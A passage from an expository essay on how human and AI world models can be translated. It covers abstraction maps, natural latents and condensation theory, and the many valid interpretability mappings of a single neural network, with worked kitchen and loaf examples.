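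Din and Wilson recommend choosing the ratio to suit the data, such as the ratio based on residential addresses for home inspections. For rat sightings, which can happen at any kind of address, they used all addresses. They checked the estimates against the exact locations of the sightings that New Yorkers reported in 2017. The estimates for whole boroughs were within 6% of the true counts. For about two thirds of tracts, the estimate was within about eight reported sightings, but the worst errors were nearly 60. Large errors clustered in places such as north Brooklyn and the Upper West Side, and they conclude that addresses may not be the best basis for estimates there. So even if we have a complete list of low-level states and have worked out both maps, the translation can be poor if the weights don't match what we want to translate.

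The files use address records that leave out ZIP codes serving only post office boxes, so those ZIP codes match no tract. The ratios change as people construct and demolish buildings, and HUD updates them every quarter. HUD warns against using the ZIP-to-tract file to translate from tracts to ZIP codes. That direction has a separate file because P(ZIP code | tract) divides by the number of addresses in the tract instead of the number in the ZIP code.

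### Switching to a description that cuts across the old one

Two descriptions of the same things may also be cross-cutting. Suppose two shop assistants describe four loaves. Ann records only when each loaf was baked. She reasons that bread dries out and spoils with age, so she labels today's loaves good and moist, and last week's spoiled and dry. Ben records only whether each loaf is light or heavy. He reasons that water makes bread heavy and helps mould grow, so he labels the light loaves good and dry, and the heavy ones spoiled and moist.

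| Loaf | Baked | Weight | Ann's labels | Ben's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | today | light | good, moist | good, dry |
| 2 | today | heavy | good, moist | spoiled, moist |
| 3 | last week | light | spoiled, dry | good, dry |
| 4 | last week | heavy | spoiled, dry | spoiled, moist |

Ann's description produces the pairs (good, moist) and (spoiled, dry). Ben's produces (good, dry) and (spoiled, moist). Each correspondence is one-to-one, so each appears to translate perfectly between the human and AI models, but the two have no pair in common.

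The correspondences would have to agree if Ann's and Ben's descriptions had a common refinement that respected both maps. A common refinement is a more detailed description that maps onto each of theirs. It respects the maps if each of its states gets the same human label and the same AI label through Ann's description as through Ben's. By the result on adding detail, such a refinement would produce the same correspondence as each of their descriptions. The list of four loaves refines both descriptions, but it doesn't respect the maps. For example, loaf 2 is good according to Ann and spoiled according to Ben.

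At least one of them must therefore be wrong about some loaf. Suppose they cut the loaves open and find that Ann was right about which are spoiled and Ben was right about which are dry. The four loaves then have all four possible pairs of labels. Neither dictionary works, because in this shop an item's moisture doesn't predict whether it is spoiled. Both dictionaries looked exact only because each description was too coarse to determine both labels.

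Two low-level descriptions can produce the same R even if neither refines the other. For example, one person might record each food item and the colour of its packaging, while another records the item and its shelf. A record of item, colour and shelf refines both. Since colour and shelf don't affect any label, all three descriptions produce the same R.

This works because Ann and Ben both record the item. If a description determines the human state, any things it groups together must have the same human state. Ann groups loaf 1 with loaf 2, and Ben groups loaf 1 with loaf 3 and loaf 2 with loaf 4. So a human state that both descriptions determine must be the same for all four loaves. Two descriptions can both be adequate only if each includes every distinction that the human and AI models make.

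The existence of a common refinement is not independent evidence that two descriptions agree because, mathematically, a refinement that respects both maps exists exactly when the two correspondences are already equal. If they are equal, we can build a refinement by pairing each state of one description with every state of the other that has the same two labels. Every state has at least one partner, because both descriptions produce the same pairs of labels. The reason to expect agreement is that both descriptions are about one actual kitchen and label its contents correctly.

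### Whether there has to be a most detailed level

Perhaps physics could provide the low-level description we need. If there were a most detailed description of the world, every other adequate description would be a coarser version of it, and we could use it to define the correspondence once and for all.

*Levels* (List, 2019) gives a general account of how such descriptions fit together. It associates each level with its own set of possible worlds. A world at the chemical level settles all the chemical facts and nothing more. A higher level supervenes on a lower one when the lower-level facts determine the higher-level facts. List represents this with a function that maps each lower-level world to a higher-level world and reaches every higher-level world. Our abstraction maps are functions of this kind once we drop any coarse states that nothing in L maps to.

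In List's framework, following one such function with another gives a third, and there is at most one function from any level to any other. The condition on labels therefore holds. Suppose L′ lies below L, and L lies below the human model. Going from L′ to L by p and then to the human model gives a function from L′ to the human model. Only one is allowed, so it must be f′, and f′ factors through p. The same argument applies to g′. Any two candidates for L with a common lower level must therefore produce the same R. Ann's and Ben's maps can't both belong to a system of levels that includes the four loaves, because they give two different functions from the loaves to the human model.

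List also considers levels with probabilities, where the probability of a higher-level event is the probability of the set of lower-level histories that realise it. This is the condition that the weights agree. List calls it a simplifying assumption. If each level instead had its own probabilities, two descriptions could share R but give different couplings.

The framework does not require a bottom level. Levels also need not form a single line. Biological and geological facts presumably both depend on physical facts, but neither kind determines the other. There could be several lowest levels with no common level beneath them, or levels could continue downwards forever. List suggests that we can always add a hypothetical lowest level, called an inverse limit, as a mathematical construct.

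Dewar and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. If a system consists of two levels, each of which depends only on itself, it has no inverse limit. As a substitute, they consider a new level that pairs every world of one level with every world of the other. But this would be useless for translation, because if we built L by pairing every human state with every AI state, every box in the table would be full. A lower level helps only if it leaves out combinations that can't occur, and we have to learn from the world which combinations those are.

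It is also unclear whether nature has a bottom level. Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, argues that we have no evidence for one and should withhold belief about whether it exists. Physicists have repeatedly found smaller structure inside what they took to be basic, first in atoms, then in protons and neutrons. They have also been poor at predicting when this will end. In 1979 Stephen Hawking expected theoretical physics to be complete by the end of the century, based on a theory that is now defunct. Even a complete theory might not be about particles, and if it were, the particles might have parts.

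Philosophers still disagree about this. Callender (2001), in *Why Be a Fundamentalist*, was unconvinced by an early version of the argument, and Schaffer later moved away from his 2003 position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) describes three competing views: chains of dependence end in a foundation, go on forever, or form loops.

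We don't need to know who is right to relate two world models. Suppose we have an adequate description of the kitchen, a more detailed one below it, another below that, and so on without end. If each step keeps the labels, it also keeps R, so every description in the sequence produces the same correspondence, even though the sequence has no last member. More generally, all the candidates for L agree if every pair of them has a common refinement that respects both maps. No single description has to refine them all.

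Schaffer discusses a related possibility, in which matter divides forever but the divisions eventually become "boring". Pascal, for example, imagined that every piece of matter contains a tiny universe, which contains still tinier universes, and so on. If the properties of the parts always followed from those of the whole, a description at one level would determine everything below it as well as everything above. Translation requires much less. L has to determine whether a loaf is good and whether it is dry, but the loaf's parts can have properties that L doesn't determine.

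Having no lowest level of description would cause trouble only if the labels depended on ever finer detail. Suppose a person calls a loaf large if its exact weight is at least 500 grams. If a scale that rounds to the nearest gram shows 500 grams, the person can't tell whether the loaf is large. A finer scale would settle some of these cases but leave others open, and so would every finer scale after it. Few human categories are that precise, so this is probably not a serious problem in a kitchen.

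A more practical concern is whether two people's descriptions are compatible, which they can test without any physics. The grocer and the chemist can label the same items and compare their labels. A single item with conflicting labels shows that at least one of them is using the wrong map or too coarse a description. If they agree on many varied items, that is good evidence that their descriptions will lead to the same correspondence, at least for items of those kinds. Some theorems assume even less common ground, only observations that both agents share.

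## When shared observations fix the correspondence

The grocer and the chemist could compare labels because both could point to the same items. Two theories from 2025 assume less. They start with two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe, and give conditions under which a concept in one agent's model must also be present in the other's. Neither theory requires anyone to list low-level states or write down an abstraction map.

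*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats one latent variable at a time, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation treats a whole system of latent variables, each relevant to different observations.

### Mediators and redundant variables

Suppose a bakery delivers a sliced loaf that is rye or white with equal probability. Every slice shows whether the loaf is rye or white, and each is thick or thin at random. Let X₁ be the first slice and X₂ the second.

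A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. The grain is a mediator, because once we know the loaf is rye, we can't learn anything more about the second slice from the first. A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines it. The grain is redundant, since either slice shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The pair "grain and thickness of the first slice" is a mediator but not a natural latent, because the second slice doesn't show how thick the first one is.

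Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. We can work out Λ′ from either slice, so both slices always give the same value. Fixing the value of Λ makes the slices independent. Two independent slices can be certain to give the same value only if just one value is possible, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

To apply this to a person and an AI, let Λ_H be a latent variable in the person's model and Λ_A one in the AI's. The theorem needs three assumptions:

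- Both agents assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about other observations.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variable is a mediator, so it fully explains why the two observations are related.

If Λ_H is also redundant, it is a function of Λ_A, so R is a function from AI states to human states. For example, an AI that tracks the grain and the thickness of the first slice has four states, and each corresponds to only one grain. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so R is one-to-one.

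Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that under these assumptions the person can be sure of a translation only if Λ_H is redundant. The AI might use the first slice as its latent variable, which is allowed because X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁. Λ_H is then a function of the AI's latent only if the first slice determines Λ_H. The AI might instead use the second slice, so that has to determine Λ_H too.

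The converse is about what can be guaranteed for every AI that meets the assumptions, including one that only memorises a slice. A particular AI may still have a counterpart for a non-redundant human concept, but the person would need some other reason to expect one.

### How the theorem handles errors

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It uses entropy, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something we already know has zero.

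The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains, on average, after seeing one of the observations. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red,

with one redundancy error for each of the two observations.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of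 one half. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

This bound is fairly loose. The first batch determines its own median perfectly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. Batches with 510 heads and 990 heads have the same median, but we would expect very different second batches after seeing them. The median still translates, because a person's concept is a function of the AI's latent whenever the concept is redundant and the AI's latent is a mediator, even if the concept is much too coarse to explain the observations.

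However, a bound of a small number of bits can still allow a serious failure, because rare cases barely affect the number of bits, just as they barely affect Armstrong's measure of mismatch. If one food item in a hundred is poisoned, whether an item is poisoned has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so an AI that knows nothing about the poison would satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. The bound is informative only when it is small compared with the entropy of the concept.

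### The missing joint distribution

The approximate theorem is about a single joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and both latents, but neither agent's model contains such a distribution. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent variable by its conditional distribution given the observables. The person's model therefore relates Λ_H to the observations, and the AI's model relates Λ_A to them, but neither specifies how the two latents vary together.

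In the exact case, if Λ_H is redundant, the observations determine it, so its relation to Λ_A follows from the AI's own model. In the approximate case, the coupling problem returns. Suppose each agent's latent matches the grain for 99% of loaves and is wrong at random for the rest. The two models don't determine whether the latents are wrong about the same loaves, in which case they always agree, or about different loaves, in which case they disagree about 2% of all loaves.

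The theorem's bound on the uncertainty holds for every way of combining the two models, without further assumptions. The mediation error depends only on the observations and Λ_A, and the redundancy error depends only on the observations and Λ_H, so neither changes with the combination. At least one combination always exists, because the agents agree about the observations and we can draw the two latents independently given the observations. But we need more than the two models to know the actual translation rule, including whether the agents make the same mistakes.

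### When natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. For one to exist, some feature of X₁ must always equal some feature of X₂, and the two observations must otherwise be independent. We designed the example so that grain meets this condition.

The more interesting cases are approximate. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from any moderately sized chunk, and the detailed states of far-apart chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Slow processes provide other cases. If we look at a kitchen on Monday and again on Friday, the crumbs on the counter are unrelated but the oven is in the same place. Whatever persists while everything else gets scrambled is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

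Grouping the observations well can help a great deal. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant over 1,000 separate rolls. But if we treat the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂, either half gives a good estimate of the bias.

This also means the division into X₁ and X₂ can determine which concepts exist. Suppose two loaves have independently chosen grains, and we have two slices of each. If X₁ contains both slices of one loaf and X₂ contains both slices of the other, the observations are independent and no informative variable is redundant. If X₁ contains one slice from each loaf and X₂ contains the other two slices, the pair of grains is a natural latent. Two agents who divided the slices differently would get different guarantees.

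Equal predictions may be the hardest assumption to meet with a very capable AI, since we usually want such an AI to predict better than we do. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so we could look for a few observations that both agents predict equally well. For example, a person who has never heard of bacteria can match the AI in predicting that two slices of a loaf will have the same grain. The theorem gives no guarantee for observations that only the AI can predict.

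### A correction to the theory

Requiring each observation to determine a latent is strict, since even a million flips don't determine a coin's exact bias. The resampling post uses a looser version of redundancy, in which each observation only has to give about as much information about the latent as all the observations together.

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published in August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed that an approximately redundant latent stays approximately redundant if we discard its value and draw a new one using only X₂. The new value can't carry any information about X₁ beyond what X₂ provides, so half of the redundancy condition holds perfectly, and they argued that the other half would still hold approximately.

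Two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found a mistake in the proof that October. They gave a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the original one, and later examples showed that this ratio could be arbitrarily large. The proof measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under the original distribution, but resampling can make those outcomes common.

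*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a replacement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so it also counts outcomes that are common under only one of them. By this measure, each of the three errors (two for redundancy and one for mediation) is at most five times as large after resampling as the sum of all three was before. Lorell was unsure whether this is the right measure for latents in general. The translation theorem doesn't use resampling, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

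### Condensation

Most world models contain more than one concept, and different concepts are relevant to different observations. Eisenstat's theory is about how well a system of latent variables organises the information in a list of given variables, X₁ to Xₙ. The given variables could be observations or any other quantities that the agents already share.

Abram Demski's 2025 review of the theory, *Condensation*, compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, so it helps to put shared information in one notebook and keep irrelevant information out of it.

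In the theory, each notebook is a latent variable Y_S, where S is the set of given variables it contributes to. We must be able to reconstruct each given variable from the latents that contribute to it. If someone asks about a set T of given variables, the conditioned score is

score(T) = the sum of H(Y_S | every latent whose set strictly contains S), over all S that overlap T.

The score counts only the information each latent adds to the broader ones, because those have already been retrieved. For any set T of given variables, the score is at least their joint entropy, since we have to be able to reconstruct them from the latents. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every T.

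For example, suppose a crate holds three loaves. All three are rye or all three are white, with equal probability, and each is independently large or small. The table gives the score, in bits, for questions about one, two or three loaves.

| Arrangement | One loaf | Two loaves | Three loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a separate record of each loaf | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| one record of the whole crate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
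| the grain once, and each size separately | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Separate records repeat the grain, and looking up one loaf in the single record also returns the sizes of the others. Only the third arrangement is perfect. Ordinary compression wouldn't distinguish it from the single record, because both contain four bits in total.

### Why good condensations agree

In a perfect condensation, any one of the given variables in S determines Y_S. Two groups of latents are also independent given the latents they share, provided each group includes all the broader latents above its members.

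Theorem 5.15 of Eisenstat's paper uses these properties to compare two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set S, the latent for S and all the latents whose sets contain S, taken together, determine the corresponding latents in the other condensation, and vice versa.

We can prove this by applying the mediator theorem repeatedly. Suppose S contains X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each of them alone determines the first model's bundle. In the second model, the latents behind X₁ and those behind X₂ are independent given the latents that contribute to both, so these shared latents determine the first model's bundle. The latents behind X₃ also determine it, so by the same argument, the latents that contribute to all three do too. These latents are the second model's bundle. The proof in the other direction is the same.

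Individual latents needn't match when taken apart from their bundles. Suppose every loaf carries the stamp of one of two bakeries, and one bakery mostly makes rye while the other mostly makes white. All the loaves in a delivery have the same stamp, but only loaves 1 and 2 are certain to share a grain. Both agents have a latent for the bakery. One agent has a second latent for the grain of loaves 1 and 2, while the other's second latent is whether that grain is usual or unusual for the bakery. We can translate "rye" or "unusual" into the other agent's terms only if we also know the bakery.

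Theorem 6.8, the approximate version, bounds the uncertainty about one model's latents given a chosen collection of the other's. The bound adds up two kinds of error: uncertainty in recovering the first model's latents from several groups of given variables, and dependence that remains between the second model's latents when there should be none. The collection can be slightly larger than the matching bundle, which helps when information has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

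Natural latents are a special case. We can let a natural latent over all the given variables contribute to each of them, and also keep each given variable as a latent of its own. The score for T is then the entropy of the natural latent plus the conditional entropy of the variables in T given that latent. This equals the minimum because any one of the variables determines the natural latent. Two natural latents therefore give two perfect condensations. In each, the natural latent is the only latent that contributes to every given variable, so the two natural latents determine each other.

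Condensation also covers cases where no single natural latent exists. Suppose loaves 1 and 2 share one grain and loaves 3 and 4 share another, chosen independently. A mediator for all four loaves has to include both grains, but loaf 1 doesn't reveal the grain of loaf 3. A condensation can have a separate latent for each pair.

### Limits of condensation

Some sets of variables have no perfect or nearly perfect condensation. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose tea or coffee, and a third variable records whether they chose the same drink. Any two of these variables are independent, so no informative latent is a function of both. Without shared latents, looking up all three variables takes three bits, although two bits determine all three. Demski notes that this happens because interaction information, a measure of what several variables share jointly, can be negative.

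Demski is also concerned that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. It assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which Demski finds hard to justify except by the results these assumptions lead to. A reader of the review asked why the theory should give any hope for interpretability, since different AIs may not organise data in the same way. Demski replied that the theory is some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem similarly, because it proves that they do under some conditions. The reader remained pessimistic about such theories in general, arguing that questionable assumptions can narrow what a theorem covers in ways that are easy to miss. Demski's claim seems fair, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the theory's conditions match real minds.

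The theory also has an algorithmic version, which replaces probabilities with the lengths of programs that produce particular strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a flaw in this version, using the example of a random binary string in which 70% of the digits are ones. We would like one latent for the 70% and a separate latent for each digit. Each digit carries only about 0.88 bits of information, but a string that stores it separately can't be shorter than one bit, so recording the 70% doesn't shorten the description. The model will either omit the 70% latent or combine several digits into one latent. One possible remedy is to have the top latent generate a probability distribution over the others.

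### Weaker conditions and the random walk

In most real data, a single observation doesn't determine the concepts behind it. Work in 2026 therefore studied "almost perfect" condensations, in which a latent only has to be recoverable from any large enough group of the variables it contributes to. Suppose each observation is the sum of two dice from a collection with unknown biases. A die's bias can be recovered from many sums that involve it, even though each sum reveals little about either die.

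How closely two such models match depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that different latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables. If both models have well-separated latents, the latents should match one to one. If only one model does, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither does, each latent should be approximately a function of a few latents in the other model. Researchers have only sketched parts of these results, and the one-to-one match may need a further condition.

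A random walk shows why a weaker kind of match is useful. Suppose a walker starts at 0 and takes 1,000 steps, each one unit left or right with equal probability. We can summarise the walk by recording the position at some cut point, which makes the parts before and after it independent. We can then cut each part again in the same way, and so on. Any choice of cut points gives a model that explains the dependence perfectly.

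Suppose the person first cuts at step 500. The AI first cuts at step 400, then at 700, 550 and 475, each time dividing the stretch that contains step 500. No record in the AI's model matches the position at step 500. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) when we estimate that position from the AI's records.

| AI records used | Typical error at step 500 |
|---|---|
| none | 22.4 |
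| step 400 | 10.0 |
| steps 400 and 700 | 8.2 |
| steps 400 and 550 | 5.8 |
| steps 475 and 550 | 4.1 |

Two well-chosen records are enough for a good estimate, and we could estimate the AI's records from the person's in the same way. Neither the person's main record nor the AI's determines the other, yet the two models as a whole translate fairly well. This suggests that we should sometimes look for a few AI concepts that jointly approximate a human one, instead of a single counterpart.

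It is unclear how far this extends. Requiring good separation causes trouble whenever concepts come in a continuous range of sizes, such as a tree, its branches and its twigs in a picture. If the part of the picture we need to work out the tree's shape always includes a particular branch, we can't cleanly separate the tree from the branch.

### Comparison with the span

Both theories fit the picture of two maps from a shared source, L. If the person and the AI both use the grain as a natural latent, a single slice can serve as L, because it determines both of their states. If only the person's latent is natural, the AI's may include things that the slices don't show, so L has to consist of the slices together with Λ_A. In a perfect condensation, every latent is a function of the given variables, so these variables can serve as L for both models. Such an L contains far less than a full description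 of the kitchen. The shared predictions also supply the weights, which R alone could not provide.

In return, the theories cover fewer concepts. In the kitchen example, the AI tracked moisture and had no state for "spoiled". Suppose X₁ is how an item looks, X₂ is how it smells, and both always show whether it is spoiled. This AI can't explain why food that looks mouldy also smells bad, so its latent isn't a mediator and the theorem doesn't apply. An AI that could explain this would have to track spoilage, and its model would no longer cut across the person's on that point. So the theorem mostly identifies cases in which a human concept can't be missing from the AI's model. When the concept is missing, a span still gives a correspondence, with probabilities if we know the weights.

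Two agents can each have natural latents and still have cross-cutting models. A person might explain how the look and smell of food are related, while an AI explains how its weight and texture are related. Spoilage is then a natural latent for look and smell, moisture is a natural latent for weight and texture, and neither agent has to track the other's latent.

Many human categories also fail the redundancy condition. Food is good only if nothing is wrong with it, and different observations reveal different problems. We can see mould and smell rot, but we may not be able to see or smell salmonella. No single observation determines that the food is good, so the person can't rely on the theorem to find "good" in the AI's model.

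Redundancy is an especially awkward requirement for values. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the difference between being happy and looking happy. That difference would disappear if the friend's face and voice each determined whether the friend was happy. If the face and voice are misleading only 1% of the time, happiness is still approximately a natural latent, but an AI that tracks only whether the friend looks happy can satisfy the error bound.

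## Whether the abstraction maps themselves are determined

So far we have taken both abstraction maps as given. In practice, we have to work out which low-level states fall under each of the AI's states and each of the person's. A wrong map gives a wrong correspondence, however good L is. We can test a candidate map, but very different maps sometimes pass the same tests.

### Two maps that pass the same tests

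Suppose an AI sorts four foods into two states, which we call 1 and 2 because we don't know what they stand for. We know only that each state covers two of the foods and that nothing changes state in the fridge. Both g and g′ in the table fit these facts.

| Food | Human state (f) | AI state under g | AI state under g′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh bread | good | 1 | 1 |
| fresh salad | good | 2 | 1 |
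| mouldy soup | spoiled | 2 | 2 |
| mouldy bread | spoiled | 1 | 2 |

If g is right, the AI tracks moisture, all four pairs of states occur, and we can't infer from the AI's state whether food is good. If g′ is right, the AI's states translate perfectly as "good" and "spoiled". Someone who wrongly believed g′ would have the AI throw out everything in state 2, which would waste the salad and leave the mouldy bread on the shelf.

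We get g′ from g by swapping the salad and the mouldy bread. In general, let σ be a symmetry of L, meaning a one-to-one rearrangement of the low-level states that preserves everything the tests depend on. If g passes the tests, so does g∘σ, which applies σ first and then g. The new correspondence is

R′ = {(f(l), g(σ(l))) : l in L}.

R′ equals R if σ never changes an item's human state, because (f(l), g(σ(l))) is then the same pair as (f(σ(l)), g(σ(l))), and σ(l) runs through all of L as l does. R′ also equals R if σ never changes an item's AI state. The swap in the table changes both states. Applying σ to both maps would also leave R unchanged, so the translation still works if we make the same mistake about the person as about the AI.

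For some symmetries, no test can tell us which abstraction map is right. If a coin is under a cup that nobody can lift, abstraction maps prevent an AI from confusing heads with tails only if we already know which AI state means heads. In the kitchen example, we could test the map by showing the AI a salad and reading its state. If its sensors work and it goes into state 2, g′ is wrong. But to read the AI's state, we have to find it among the network's activations, which requires another map.

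### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies maps of this second kind, from a neural network to an algorithm. An alignment map recodes each layer's activations as the same number of new variables, without losing information. Some of the new variables represent variables in the algorithm.

In one of their tasks, a network gets four objects, a, b, c and d, and must decide whether the statements "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm works out each statement and then compares them. For the input 1, 2, 3, 3, only "c = d" is true, so the answer is no. We can intervene by replacing the algorithm's value for "a = b" with its value for an input that starts 4, 4. Both statements then count as true, so the answer becomes yes. To do the same in the network, we set the new variables that stand for "a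 = b" to their values for the other input, convert all the new variables back to activations and let the network finish. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can take any form, some map gives perfect accuracy for any algorithm that solves the task. They made five assumptions:

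- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activations lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
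- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Each layer's activations identify the input, by the second assumption. Since there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, we can choose new variables that each identify the input on their own. Any one of them therefore determines every variable in the algorithm.

When a test replaces one new variable with its value for a different input, it creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can convert this combination to any unused activations, so we work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give that answer. There are always enough of these because the network is continuous, which means that all activations close enough to suitable ones also work. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and the network outputs the result. Sutter and colleagues describe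 this as extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports that such maps can often be learned in practice. Its experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and short stories. In one story, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records which of the two people acts in the second sentence. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even for randomly initialised models, which are untrained and can't do the task. This goes beyond the paper's theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the largest model had finished training.

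Another of their experiments had a known right answer. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same result but have different intermediate steps. They trained small networks to use the steps of one formula or the other. In the layer they had trained to hold these steps, linear maps gave perfect accuracy for the formula the network used, and only about 65% or 75% for the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished.

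### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed the function perfectly without the rest. These circuits had 45,543 consistent readings as logic gates, about 536 per circuit on average. The researchers also searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms could be implemented. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

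As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one.

Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, at least up to four functions. This may be good news for large models, which learn many tasks. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits. The maps in these experiments were also fairly simple, since they assigned groups of neurons to 0 or 1 without recoding whole layers.

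The counts overstate the problem for translation. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two maps that always give the same coarse state lead to the same R, even if they depend on different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups alignments that share an interpretation into classes. Translation would only require identifying the right class.

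Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. This view is reasonable for many purposes, but the kitchen maps g and g′ led to the same predictions about the fridge and opposite advice about the mouldy bread.

### From networks to the world

These results apply directly to reading an AI's state from its activations. Whether they also apply to a map from the world to a coarse model depends on how constrained that map is.

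If L is detailed enough, every item we test is in a different low-level state, since no two loaves have exactly the same crumbs. If the map can also be any function, some map will fit whatever labels we give the tested items, and those labels don't restrict how the map labels untested items. With two coarse states and 20 untested items, 2²⁰ (more than a million) maps fit the same tests.

Interventions in the world constrain the alignment map more than interventions in the network do. In the theorem, the map determines which activations result from replacing a variable. But when we put a loaf in water, physics determines what happens to it, and the map determines only how we label the result. The proof would carry over only if the map could also determine which physical changes count as "making the loaf moist", and if the world, like the network, had unused states that lead to every outcome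 the map requires.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met a similar problem in the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can therefore map the rock's states over seven minutes onto those of a machine that alternates between states A and B. We let "A" cover all the physical states the rock passes through in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "B" cover those in minutes 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would.

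Chalmers objects that this reproduces only one run. To implement the machine, the rock would have to move from A to B whenever it was in an A state, even if the weather had been different. The rules for any states that never came up must hold too. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes this appeal to what would have happened.

Chalmers shows that the stricter requirement is still too easy to meet. For machines without inputs, any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it. For machines with inputs, it is enough for the object to have a dial, keep a record of every input and give the right outputs. For example, a device that prints zero whatever its input would, if given a dial and an input record, also implement a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then prints zero regardless. Like the input record, the assumption of Sutter and colleagues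 that different inputs produce different activations ensures that the state contains the whole input, so the map can do all the computing.

Chalmers responds by considering machines whose state has several components, and requires each component to occupy its own region of the object. An object could pass this test spuriously only if every region stored the previous contents of all the regions. With three regions, the stored records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic object. Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary object of this kind shouldn't count, but leaves open how to exclude it. He also concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

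Alignment maps don't meet this requirement, because each new variable can depend on every neuron in a layer. But banning maps that mix neurons would rule out too much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the task with four objects. Researchers couldn't find the natural algorithm in separate sets of neurons, but found it after rotating the space of activations. The paper therefore defines implementation relative to a permitted class of recodings, which leaves us to decide which class to permit.

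### Linear maps can fail too

Linear maps are the obvious candidate. They picked out the right formula in the experiment with a known answer. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody in 2025 knew of a large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks do. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use.

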